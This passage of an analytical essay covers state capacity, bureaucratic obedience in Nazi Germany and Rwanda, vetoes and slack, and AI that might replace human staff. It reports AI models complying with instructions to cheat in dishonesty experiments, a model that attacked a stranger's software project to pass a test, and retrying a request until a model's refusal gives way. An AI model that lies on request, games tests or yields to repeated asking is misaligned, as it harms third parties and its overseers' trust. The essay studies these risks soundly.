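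The 744 incidents also count slightly against the idea that capacity amplifies any goal. German law protected Jews before 1933, so one might expect more capable local governments to have protected them better. Earlier drafts of the study reported that they did. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* (2022) describes effective governments as better at both protecting and persecuting Jews, and Heldring (2023), in *Bureaucracy as a Tool for Politicians*, still reported less anti-Jewish violence in Prussian areas under the Weimar Republic. The 2025 version finds no such difference. The remaining evidence that the same capacity also did good comes from taxes and public services.

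Another possibility is that people in formerly Prussian towns were more obedient rather than more able. Heldring adjusted for crime and for about 4,000 cases of treason against the Nazi regime, and the result did not change. The effect was also no larger in places that had been Prussian for longer. But few officials who quietly disliked an order would have stood trial for treason, so obedience may still be part of the explanation.

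### Where the effect was weaker

To look for conditions that limit abuse, Heldring split the municipalities in half by four characteristics and measured the Prussian effect in each half. Converted to percentages, his estimates of the extra deportations are:

| Characteristic | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi vote in 1933 | 32% | 14% |
| Deportations in the region before they became national policy | 68% | 36% |
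| Office staff relative to manual workers in local government | 55% | 30% |
| Tenured civil servants relative to other office staff | 80% | 25% |

The lower-half figures for the Nazi vote and for tenure are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Heldring takes the vote as a sign of electoral oversight, early deportations as a sign of fanatical regional leaders, and the two staffing ratios as signs of hierarchy and of a rule-bound culture. He concludes that democratic oversight, leadership and bureaucratic culture all affect whether a later government can abuse state capacity.

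The table supports this only weakly. The margins of error are wide, and the gap between the two halves comes close to statistical significance only for tenure. The Nazis had abolished elections by the time of the deportations, so the 1933 vote measures residents' approval of the party more than their power to remove officials.

The result for tenure is a problem for the optimistic view, because a job for life is supposed to make it easier for an official to refuse orders. But in April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that let it dismiss civil servants who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. After that, tenure no longer protected officials who objected, and many of those most likely to object were gone.

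Weber's prediction also concerned illegal orders, but the Nazis took care to make each step of the persecution legal first. Heldring accepts that nobody knows how the same officials would have responded to plainly unlawful orders. Kellogg Insight contrasts them with the local officials in Georgia who rebuffed a sitting US president's attempt to overturn an election.

Motive also mattered. Across Germany, the Prussian effect was larger in places with a history of medieval anti-Semitism, probably because more residents helped the authorities. But the effect also appeared in towns that had never had a medieval pogrom.

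### Rwanda and the habit of obedience

In Rwanda the government's demands changed twice within a decade. From 1990 to 1993 it fought a rebel army. In 1994 it organised a genocide in which soldiers, militias and ordinary Hutu civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The rebels then took power, and until about 2000 the new government fought perpetrators of the genocide. In *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (2019; journal version 2021), Heldring asked whether places with a longer history of central rule responded differently to these demands.

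Rwanda's precolonial kingdom spread outward from the centre of the country, absorbing some districts around 1700 and others only shortly before colonisation in 1897. Heldring measured participation in the genocide by the share of each area's 1991 population whom village courts later prosecuted for organising or committing violence, which averaged about 8 percent. He estimates that an additional century of central rule raised this share by about 8 percentage points, roughly doubling it. In the years just before and after the genocide, an additional century of central rule meant 37 percent fewer violent events.

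The kingdom might have conquered the most fertile or most docile districts first, and the violence there in 1994 might have differed for other reasons. Heldring therefore used distance from Nyanza, an early capital, as an *instrument*. The kingdom's armies set out from the centre, so districts nearer Nyanza tended to come under its rule earlier. He estimated the effect of central rule using only the differences in timing that this distance predicts. The method works if distance from Nyanza has no other connection with the violence. Supporting this, he found that the land around Nyanza had not been more densely settled before the kingdom, and was not flatter or better for growing bananas, the main food crop.

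Without the instrument, an additional century is associated with an increase of only 3 percentage points, so the doubling depends on using it. Geography may also confound the result, because the kingdom's heartland, the highest concentration of Tutsi and much of the genocide's violence were all in the south, while most of the fighting in other years was in the north. Heldring compared places within the same province and adjusted for distance to the border and, in some tests, for the Tutsi share of the population. The results held, but the timing of conquest varies across only 50 precolonial districts, which is a small number for separating so many influences.

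The pattern within the genocide fits his explanation. Longer central rule had a stronger effect on civilian participation where more people owned radios, which the government used to call for violence. The effect also seemed to occur mainly where the mayor belonged to the ruling party, although there were too few opposition mayors for a firm comparison.

In 2014 Heldring tested obedience directly with 420 people from 21 villages on either side of the Akanyaru river, which had been the kingdom's border for about a century until 1799. Each participant sat alone and unobserved in a room with thirty piles of two 100-franc coins, worth about a week's wages in total, and flipped another coin once for each pile. They were supposed to put 100 francs in an envelope for the government after heads and keep the whole pile after tails. Nobody could later trace the money to a participant. If everyone had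 obeyed, the government would have received an average of 1,500 francs per person. People on the side with the longer history of central rule paid 13 percent more than people across the river, a difference of about 9 percent of the 1,500 francs.

Where participants grew up appeared to matter more than where they lived. This suggests that families pass on a norm of obedience, though the comparison relies on the tenth of participants who had moved across the river. In national surveys, people in areas with longer central rule were less likely to speak up at village meetings. Women there also reported less abuse by their partners after a new constitution outlawed violence against women, so the same norm of obedience may have helped a much better policy take effect.

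Yet these areas had no better public services than others. Heldring therefore attributes the violence to obedience among citizens rather than to the capacity of the modern state. *State Capacity and Violence*, an earlier version that used the land's suitability for cattle as its instrument, had given state capacity a central role. A government can reach its goals through able officials or through a willing population, and Rwanda is evidence about willingness. Long central rule does not always produce such willingness. In a similar experiment in the Congo, people from the former Kuba kingdom were *less* likely to follow the rule. Heldring suggests that the Kuba's laws and courts took the place of the social norms that Rwanda relied on, and so weakened those norms among the Kuba.

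Describing the Rwandan government of 1990 to 1993 as pursuing peace is also generous, since it murdered political opponents and organised practice killings. It told most citizens not to help the rebels. Their obedience reduced violence, but it also helped keep in power the government that then organised the genocide.

### Do weak or strong states do more harm?

Neither study weighs these harms against what capable states do for people in ordinary times. Dincecco and Wang show that in Western Europe between 1650 and 1913, states that raised more revenue tended to have richer citizens, and that the pattern is similar today. This may be partly because rich people are easier to tax. But Dincecco and Wang also cite studies from Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia designed to separate cause from effect, which find that state capacity raises development. *State Capacity and Public Goods*, for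 example, uses the timing of plagues that had upset local politics to estimate the effects of institutional reforms in German cities in the 1500s. The reformed cities attracted and produced more educated people, and grew faster.

Public health needs some of the same skills that Leipzig's officials used in 1942. The campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s depended on health workers who searched for cases, then traced and vaccinated everyone the patients had met. This work is much harder when a state doesn't know where its people live.

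Life without a state can also be very violent. Dincecco and Wang cite Steven Pinker's estimate that stateless societies had more than 500 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with about 10 homicides in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. Anthropologists dispute how typical Pinker's societies were, but even a much lower figure would favour having a state. Building a state can also do harm. The American Economic Association, in a summary of research on the French Revolution, warns that policies to extract more from citizens may reduce growth and cause unrest before the state can provide services in return.

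Most cross-country research on mass killing also identifies state weakness as the danger. In *A New Look at Weak State Conditions and Genocide Risk*, Anderton and Carter (2015) studied 155 countries from 1955 to 2006 and found a higher risk of genocide in poor countries, in new states, under regimes between democracy and autocracy, and where the government faced an internal threat. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* identifies civil war, not the concentration of power, as the most consistent predictor. Weak states also typically have worse records on everyday human rights abuses than strong ones, according to *State Capacity, State Failure and Human Rights*, partly because they can't control private offenders or their own rogue agents.

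Some of this evidence may be circular. Kocher (2010), in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, argues that common uses of state capacity to explain violent conflict are tautologies. If a researcher counts a rebellion as proof that a state is weak, the link between weak states and rebellion is true by definition.

In *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered*, Uzonyi (2023) found that since 1946, governments have been less likely to begin a genocide or a mass killing of political opponents when the state has collapsed. His measure of collapse excludes violence, and his analysis allows for collapse and mass killing influencing each other. A government needs working institutions to find its victims and command its forces. Central authority broke down in Lesotho in 1998 and in the Solomon Islands from 2000 to 2002, for example, and neither case led to genocide. Uzonyi does not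 claim that collapse makes people safer overall, because rebels and other armed groups may kill more civilians.

These findings can all be true, because a weak government that fears for its survival has a motive for mass killing and often still has the means, while a collapsed one has lost the means. Weak governments can also rely on militias for force they lack. Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, argues that a combination of state strength and weakness determines how militias become involved in mass killing. He thinks trying to build states strong enough to eliminate militias is futile, and that preventing genocide may require recruiting local armed groups as powerbrokers instead.

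The cross-country studies mostly examine whether a genocide begins, whereas the German study examines how thoroughly officials carried one out. State capacity could make genocide both rarer and deadlier. If it raises the number of victims by 45 percent, as on the Prussian side of the border, it would have to cut the chance of genocide by about 31 percent to leave the expected number of victims unchanged, because 1.45 × 0.69 is about 1. If it doubled the number of victims, it would have to halve the chance. A larger reduction would mean fewer expected victims, and a capable state also provides schools, roads and clinics in other years.

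### Carrying out a policy and choosing one

Comparisons between towns hold the national government constant, so they can't show whether capable officials make a murderous government more or less likely to come to power. *A Cursed Inheritance* (Bondeli 2025) offers some evidence on this from Prussia during the Weimar Republic. Where the state replaced police chiefs left over from the imperial regime, anti-democratic movements mobilised less and won fewer votes. Officials' loyalties may therefore affect which goals a state ends up with, as well as how well it pursues them.

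Formerly Prussian municipalities also differed from the others in many ways, including more specialised staff and higher wages, and Heldring can't say which difference mattered. Specialisation is a plausible candidate, because it divides a terrible policy into small, familiar tasks, such as updating an address or booking a tram. If so, a reform that made officials better paid but no more specialised might carry less risk. Both of his cases are also extreme. An upstream legislature that is merely indifferent to its neighbours might put less effort into a bad policy and meet more resistance.

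State capacity is also only part of decision quality. Leipzig's officials were good at carrying out a policy that others had chosen, while futarchy and the upstream legislature's adviser are meant to improve the choice itself. A state can be strong at one and weak at the other. The political scientist James Scott studied such states in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which asks why governments that wanted to improve people's lives sometimes ruined them. He concluded that the worst disasters combine four conditions:

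- The state has simplified society into maps, registers and standard categories that its officials can use.
- Its planners have an excessive confidence, which Scott calls high modernism, that science can redesign how people live.
- It is authoritarian, and willing and able to force its plans through.
- Civil society is too weak to resist.

Better methods of choosing policies would affect these conditions differently. A betting market that forecast a poor harvest might reduce the planners' confidence, which would help if they wanted the farmers to prosper, but an accurate forecast would only help planners who wanted to expel the farmers do so. Markets and advisers also need data, so they give a state more reason to complete its registers. By themselves, they don't make the state less authoritarian or its citizens better organised.

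One of Scott's cases is Tanzania, where between 1973 and 1976 the government moved at least five million people into planned villages. It hoped to give them schools, clinics and modern farms, but many of the new sites were poorly suited to farming, and officials ignored much of what the farmers knew about their land. Scott thought the campaign did far less damage than it might have, partly because the state was fairly weak and unwilling to use Stalin's methods. Many villagers fled, smuggled their crops or worked slowly.

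## Delay, vetoes and refusal as protection, and AI in the place of staff

Tanzania's villagers could slow a bad plan because the government needed them to carry it out. They were using *slack*, meaning the delay, vetoes, discretion and refusal that can slow or block a stated goal. If a goal is flawed, people may be better off when the institution is slow to reach it. Some economists have defended slack for that reason, though reformers usually treat it as waste.

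### Voters who are wrong, and heeded

The economist Bryan Caplan makes this argument about democracy in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006). He argues that most voters err in the same direction, whereas economists had often assumed that voters' mistakes cancel out, with one person underestimating the benefits of immigration for everyone who overestimates them. In a survey of the American public and professional economists, 47 percent of the public thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80 percent of the economists thought it was no reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the gap only a little.

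His explanation is that a false belief about politics does almost no harm to the person who holds it, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. People can therefore keep whichever beliefs they find most satisfying, and together they get the harmful policies they ask for. If this is right, a democracy that carried out voters' wishes more faithfully would do worse. A politician can usually depart a little from what voters want without losing office, and Caplan thinks politicians should do so when the voters are mistaken. He also suggests letting the president's Council of Economic Advisers strike down laws as "uneconomical", much as the Supreme Court strikes down unconstitutional ones.

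There may be little slack between what voters want and what governments do. Caplan and Stringham (2005), in *Mises, Bastiat, Public Opinion, and Public Choice*, contrast two accounts of why democracies adopt bad policies. In the traditional account, voters are right, but lobbyists and officials get their way while nobody is watching. Caplan and Stringham favour the other account, in which governments follow voters' mistaken views. They found that most large US spending programmes were popular, and that the public wanted about as much protection from foreign trade as it had.

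The exceptions they found include foreign aid and immigration. Majorities consistently wanted to cut foreign aid, and in 1994 close to two thirds wanted less immigration than the law allowed. Many of the people who gain from these policies are foreigners with no vote. The little room policy had to depart from majority opinion seems to have protected people in much the same position as the farmers downstream, although foreign aid was only about 1 percent of the federal budget.

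Slack can also work against outsiders or the voters. On the traditional account, it lets politicians keep sugar prices high to benefit the sugar farmers who fund their campaigns. Whether slack helps depends on whether officials have better aims or more knowledge than the voters.

Caplan is mainly concerned with mistaken beliefs rather than flawed values. A voter who thinks immigration makes everyone poorer may sincerely want everyone to prosper. Futarchy would address this mistake by leaving forecasts to prediction markets. But if voters understood the effects and gave immigrants' welfare no weight, better forecasts would not help the immigrants, though slack might.

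The philosopher David Estlund replied in Cato Unbound that tests of voters' knowledge show less than they seem to. Parents would do badly in an exam on nutrition and child development, but he would not conclude that they generally raise children badly. Such tests use questions that separate experts from everyone else, so they leave out the large amount that everyone knows. Political decisions are also partly moral, so there are no agreed correct answers to test against. Estlund accepts that voters need some competence for democracy to have authority, and takes no position on whether they have it. He also asks why experts would be entitled to rule even if they were right.

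Comparing voters to parents is generous to voters, because parents live with the results of their mistakes and Caplan's voters mostly don't. The question about authority is harder to answer. Estlund raised it against rule by experts, but it applies equally to an official who quietly departs from what voters asked for.

### Taxes that hurt enough to resist

A tax costs people more than the money they hand over, because they also spend time on paperwork and change their behaviour to avoid it, for example by working less. Economists call this extra loss *deadweight cost*, and tax reformers try to reduce it. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, point out that the loss also gives taxpayers a reason to resist tax increases.

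Their model, which they extend in a chapter of Hall and Khoo's *Essays on Government Growth* (2021), has two groups. Taxpayers spend money on lobbying and campaigns to keep taxes low, while the beneficiaries of public spending do the same to raise them. Each extra dollar that a group spends has less effect than the one before. Taxpayers go on lobbying until one more dollar would save them exactly a dollar, which is the point where

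(tax cut bought by the last dollar of lobbying) × (1 + deadweight cost of the last dollar of tax) = 1

Suppose each dollar of tax wastes another 30 cents. Taxpayers will lobby until one more dollar of lobbying would cut their taxes by only 77 cents, because avoiding 77 cents of tax saves them a dollar in all. If a reform reduces the waste to 10 cents, they stop earlier, when one more dollar of lobbying would cut their taxes by 91 cents. The beneficiaries of government spending then meet less resistance, so taxes and spending rise. Making spending programmes less wasteful has a similar effect, because the beneficiaries gain more from each dollar and lobby harder for it.

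Taxpayers can end up worse off as a result. If they paid 100 in taxes before the reform, the total cost to them was 130. After the reform, paying 100 would cost them 110 in total, but paying 125 would cost them 137.5. Leaving aside what they save on lobbying, they lose from the reform once taxes pass about 118, unless the extra spending is worth enough to them to offset the loss. At 125, the additional 25 of spending would have to be worth more than 7.5 to them.

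In the two-group model, taxpayers can't lose just by relaxing their efforts. They could have kept lobbying as hard as before and paid the same taxes with less waste, so they lose only if the beneficiaries respond by lobbying harder. Outside the model, they might also lose because each taxpayer leaves the lobbying to others. Wilson (1990), in *Are Efficiency Improvements in Government Transfer Policies Self‐Defeating in Political Equilibrium?*, derived a related result for politicians who reward interest groups in return for contributions. A more wasteful way of paying the groups can reduce total waste, because politicians then give them less.

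Becker and Mulligan compared countries between 1973 and 1990 and found that those with broad taxes at fairly flat rates had larger governments. NBER's *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government* (1999) gives the example of the US payroll tax, which began at 2 percent in the 1930s and reached about 15 percent after 21 increases. Caminada (1999), in *Efficiënte belastingen, grote overheid?*, was not convinced by an earlier version of the study. He objected that some of its indicators of an efficient tax system, such as the share of the workforce in farming, were only remotely related to taxation. He also thought causation might run the other way, since a country that wants a large government has more reason to collect its taxes efficiently. Becker and Mulligan had used wartime spending and oil shocks to argue against this.

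A better test comes from US states that adopted withholding, the deduction of income tax directly from people's pay. They adopted it at different times between 1948 and 1987, so *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (Dušek, 2006) compares states that had withholding with states that did not. Withholding brought in about 24 percent more income tax at the same rates, mostly because it made evasion harder. Total revenue rose by about 8 percent.

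Dušek attributes at most half of that rise to withholding. If withholding had only made income tax easier to collect, states should have relied less on their other taxes, but revenue from those rose too. This suggests that many states adopted withholding because they already wanted to spend more. Bagchi and Dušek (2023), in *Tax Withholding and the Size of Government*, support this interpretation with their finding that states also raised their tax rates as they introduced withholding. Dušek estimates that withholding accounts for about 9 percent of the growth in state income taxes over the period. Milton Friedman, who helped to introduce federal withholding during the Second World War, later wrote that it had made possible a government he considered much too large, but the state estimates suggest that he may have overstated its effect.

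Taxes can also grow because people stop noticing them. Finkelstein estimates in *E-ZTAX* that electronic payment made road tolls 20 to 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Drivers were much less aware of tolls they paid electronically, and the authorities that set those tolls took less account of when elections were held.

There is some evidence that easier taxation enlarges government, though by less than Friedman feared. But calling painful taxes a protection assumes that the extra spending would be worth less than it costs. Someone who thinks the state spends too little on vaccination would see the same results as a reason to introduce withholding everywhere. Painful taxes are a crude protection because they hold back good spending as well as bad.

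### What a veto costs

A veto can be more selective, but it will also stop some good proposals. Suppose a government has 100 proposals, of which 80 would each do 1 unit of good and 20 would each do 5 units of harm. If it enacts them all, the total is 80 − 100 = −20. If a second chamber stops 60 percent of the bad proposals and 30 percent of the good ones, 56 good proposals and 8 bad ones remain, and the total is 56 − 40 = +16.

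If each bad proposal did only 2 units of harm, the government would achieve 80 − 40 = 40 without the veto and 56 − 16 = 40 with it. Because the veto stops 12 bad proposals and 24 good ones, it is worth having only if a bad proposal does more than twice as much harm as a good one does good.

Adding more chambers that are just as discerning, and that make their mistakes independently, gives these results:

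| Vetoes | Good proposals enacted | Bad proposals enacted | Total if each bad one costs 5 | Total if each bad one costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| One | 56 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| Two | 39.2 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| Three | 27.4 | 1.3 | 21.0 | 24.9 |

Even when bad proposals are very harmful, the third veto does more damage than good, because by then few bad proposals are left to stop.

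Slack that stops good and bad proposals equally often, such as leaky canals, is much less useful. A shortage of clerks that prevented 30 percent of everything would change a net effect of −20 to −14, and one of 40 to 28. This helps only where the proposals do harm on balance, and enacting none of them would then be better still.

Competence makes a selective veto more valuable. If better advisers doubled the effect of every proposal, so that good ones were worth 2 and bad ones −10, the gain from the first veto would double from 36 to 72. A government that gets better at carrying out plans therefore has more reason to keep selective vetoes, at least while some of its plans remain very harmful. If the bad plans are only mildly harmful, the veto is worth nothing even after every effect is doubled.

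Whether a veto protects people depends largely on who holds it. A second chamber elected by the same upstream citizens would probably approve the dams, since its members would share the goal that ignores the farmers. It might block plans that help the farmers as often as plans that harm them. A court that enforced a river treaty would be more likely to block the harmful ones. Vetoes also preserve whatever is already in place. A chamber that could have blocked the Dutch population register in the 1930s could also have blocked a later attempt to abolish it.

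### What people and machines did with dishonest instructions

Staff can often stop a policy even though no law gives them a veto. A clerk can work slowly, lose a file, warn the people affected or resign. This protection is unreliable. German local officials, for example, cooperated with the Nazi deportations. But a ruler still has to take into account that staff might refuse, and replacing them with AI may remove that constraint.

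*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a series of experiments. In the first, 597 Americans saw the results of ten die rolls. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

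About 95 percent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a three, report a six", about 75 percent asked for honest reports. Among those who trained the program by choosing between honest and dishonest sets of examples, about half chose the honest set. Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The results were very similar in a second experiment with 801 people, in which using the program was optional.

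A person using the dial states only a goal, so someone who turns it toward profit never has to write down a lie or even think of one. Some people may have set it halfway without meaning to cheat, so the 15 percent may understate how many wanted honest reports. Still, a third to a half of the people who chose dishonest settings asked for as much profit as possible. Legislators who vote for a welfare measure and leave the policies to a market are in a similar position, because they can choose a goal without choosing how to reach it.

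Next, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and GPT-4 acted as the machine agent. Each human agent could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Neither the human agents nor GPT-4 were told whether the instructions were meant for a person or a machine.

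A further experiment used a tax game. People earned money by sorting numbers, and then had to declare their income and pay 35 percent of it to the Red Cross. Anyone who under-declared was taking money from a charity that most participants strongly supported. The table shows how often agents complied with instructions to cheat as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*:

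| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Both complied with honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time, so the people weren't simply bad at following instructions. The people also refused more often when a charity would lose, and so did GPT-4. But the amounts were tiny, and nobody risked a job by refusing. An official with a family to support might comply more often than these volunteers.

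People asked machines and human agents for about the same amount of cheating. Their die-roll instructions showed no clear difference, and in the tax game they wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85 percent for human agents. Most of the extra dishonesty when people delegated to machines therefore came from the machines' greater compliance. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If buyers choose AI systems this way, a developer whose system refuses dishonest requests may lose customers to one whose system complies.

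The researchers then ran the die-roll instructions through four models. Without extra safeguards, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 percent. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4, but the other three still complied most of the time. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. Such a ban has limited practical use, because a user who wants to cheat will not add it, and a developer can't write a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty.

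These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond very differently. The replays of Mythos 5's attack did not test compliance, since nobody had told the models to attack, but the models behaved so differently from one another that compliance probably depends heavily on training. The rates from 2025 are therefore better evidence that machines can remove the protection staff provide than that they always will.

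Köbis and colleagues also suggest that designers avoid controls that let people claim they didn't know what a system would do, and that they always leave people the option of doing a task themselves. After both doing a task themselves and delegating it, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### The many hands that a seizure of power needs

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and priorities that the company wants its models to have. Its argument for refusal is that people who try to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such an attempt needs,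 and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

Refusal gives more protection when a plan needs more agents to cooperate. Suppose a plan fails unless ten agents cooperate, and each decides independently. If each complied 42 percent of the time, as people did with the die rolls, the plan would succeed about once in 6,000 attempts. If each complied 93 percent of the time, as GPT-4 did, it would succeed nearly half the time. Real staff are less of an obstacle than this, because a ruler can replace those who refuse, and frightened people tend to do what their colleagues do.

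The assumption of independence is even weaker for AI. Officials each have their own conscience, but copies of one model have had the same training and will mostly refuse or comply together. Ten thousand copies are therefore closer to one veto than to many. That veto could be stronger than any a human workforce provides if the training is good, but if the training is bad or someone changes it, the copies may not refuse at all.

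A model can also receive the same request many times with no record of its earlier refusals. If it refuses nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once.

The constitution limits how Claude may resist. Claude can object openly and decline to take part, but it should not deceive people, sabotage work, or resist being shut down or retrained. For now, it should also generally not report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Much of the resistance that human staff offer is covert, such as losing a file or quietly warning someone, and Claude is meant to give that up. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify whether an AI system's values and judgement are good enough to trust it with such methods. The drawback is that whoever controls the training can train Claude to stop refusing, and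 Claude is not supposed to stop them.

Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate partly by how people gain it, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. These are sensible tests for detecting a coup, but the upstream legislature would pass them all, since its members won fair elections, answer to their voters and published their plans for the river. The many-hands argument therefore applies mainly when an institution's goals change later. Under the constitution, Claude should also weigh harm to third parties, which might lead it to object to the dams, but then it would be opposing a lawful government on a question of values.

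In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

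A model that followed such a rule would not have attacked a stranger's software project to pass a test, so the rule would guard well against systems that pursue an incomplete measure beyond what their users wanted. It would protect less against flawed values. For example, if the human authority is the upstream legislature, keeping its adviser under control would not protect the farmers.

### Obedience or judgement

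In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about how much authority AI should ever have. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

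Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished a system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes but less clear for much government work. An AI system that processes benefit claims is completing a task. If it handles every claim in the country and decides which doubtful cases to approve, it also determines part of the policy. Human officials have always had this kind of discretion, and voters have some control over it because ministers can issue new guidance and courts can overturn decisions.

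No design fully escapes the dilemma behind this dispute. An obedient system amplifies its user's goals, whatever they are, but a system that refuses puts its own unelected judgement in place of the user's. If the upstream legislature's adviser obeys, for example, the river runs dry. Refusing to plan the dams would save the farmers' water, but the adviser could also refuse to plan a vaccination campaign because of a mistake in its training.

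People who favour obedience can argue that human institutions at least have ways to correct bad goals, such as elections, courts and protest. There might be no way to correct a machine that has bad values and the right to act on them. It may also be easier to check that a system obeys than that its values are good. But obedience makes everything depend on whoever gives the orders, and effective states have done great harm under bad rulers. Anthropic describes its approach as a middle way that takes on some of the risks of both extremes.

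The dilemma is less severe if the system may only decline. Refusing to help is a veto, so the earlier calculation applies. A system that refused 60 percent of harmful requests and 30 percent of useful ones would be worth having only if the harmful ones were more than twice as bad as the useful ones were good. This favours refusing a short list of extreme acts, such as helping with a coup, where the harm is enormous and honest users seldom ask for anything similar. It is also a reason not to refuse whenever the system disagrees with a policy.

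Even the power only to refuse is considerable when there are few alternatives. If one company's model does most of a government's work, its refusal can stop a law from taking effect, which gives the company that wrote the model's values something like the Supreme Court's power without the public hearings. Using several models with different training would weaken this power, but it would also let an official with a bad order look for a model that will comply.

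### Institutions that no longer depend on people

Refusal works only while someone needs the people who refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence has kept whole societies roughly in line with human interests. Firms need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even when the rulers don't care about them. These reasons weaken as AI takes over these roles, which can happen without any machine rebelling if each firm or ministry replaces people whenever a machine is cheaper or better.

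The changes could reinforce one another. People who earn less have less influence as customers, and companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for rules that suit them. Citizens' anger is less of a threat to a state funded by taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence over the future, and that this would be hard to reverse because they would also be losing the means to do so.

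Becker and Mulligan's model suggests one way this could happen. In it, taxpayers restrain the government by lobbying against tax increases. If most revenue came from a few companies that ran on AI, ordinary people would have less reason to resist taxation and less to bargain with. Oil revenue is a partial precedent, since NBER notes that governments of oil-producing countries tend to spend much more when the world price is high. But Norway, whose institutions were already strong when it found oil, remained a stable democracy. Dependence on citizens is therefore one of several supports for good government, and voting rights, courts and widely shared ownership of AI companies might partly replace it.

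Kulveit and colleagues expect those formal protections to weaken too, because they have rested partly on people's economic and military importance. It is hard to know how far this is true. Many states look after people who have never been important to them in these ways, such as those with severe disabilities. But these people have relied on the votes and taxes of others who were important, and there is no example of a society in which almost nobody is.

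*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), argues that even an AI system perfectly aligned with the intentions of the organisation running it can cause bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. The upstream legislature's perfect adviser is an example. The paper concludes that AI systems and institutions need to be jointly aligned with what people value. To do this, it proposes that systems use richer descriptions of values, which separate lasting commitments from passing preferences, in areas such as negotiation and regulation.

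If upstream and downstream each had an AI negotiator that understood what its side cared about, they might find an agreement that benefits both, such as water for the farmers in dry months in return for cheap food. But the legislature would have to want to negotiate. While it can take the water for free, it has little reason to make a deal, even with better negotiators, unless the farmers have something it needs or its members come to care about them.

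A government could also keep people in certain posts on purpose, for instance by requiring a named official to read the file and sign each eviction or deportation order. This would be slow and expensive, and officials who sign hundreds of orders a day soon stop reading them. The requirement is most likely to be worthwhile where a wrong order does far more harm than a delayed one.

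## Whether better information also improves goals

Vetoes and refusals can limit how far an institution pursues a flawed goal, but they don't correct the goal. Some people hope that better information will. If institutions adopted better goals as they learned more, reformers could improve decisions without worrying much about institutions' current goals.

### Goals that rest on beliefs

Much of what people call a value is a belief about how to get something else. People who want a tariff, for example, usually want it because they think it would raise wages. *Vote on values*, an essay in favour of separating values from beliefs, treats each person's preferred policy as the result of both. It argues that people who vote for bad policies out of ignorance would presumably prefer the outcomes they voted against.

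Suppose a voter supports a tariff on clothing because she wants low-paid workers in her country to be able to buy more. She thinks it will raise their pay by 3 percent and prices by 1 percent, so they would gain about 2 percent. An economist then convinces her that pay will rise by only 0.5 percent. She now expects the workers to lose about 0.5 percent and opposes the tariff, although her goal hasn't changed. Her neighbour supports the tariff because he thinks a country should make its own clothes, and he would accept a loss of 2 percent for that. He believes the economist too but still supports the tariff.

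Full information would not change the neighbour's preference, but that preference may be reasonable. The greater worry is that neither voter gives any weight to garment workers abroad, and better forecasts alone would not protect those workers.

In *Learning About Trade*, Hongyi She (2023) tested how closely views on trade follow beliefs of this kind. In July 2022, 4,001 Americans chose between keeping imports from China, or from an unnamed low-income country, at their current level and cutting them by 30 percent. They also estimated how the cut would affect employment or weekly wages among people in their sector with their level of education. Three quarters of them then saw estimates from economic research, and everyone answered again.

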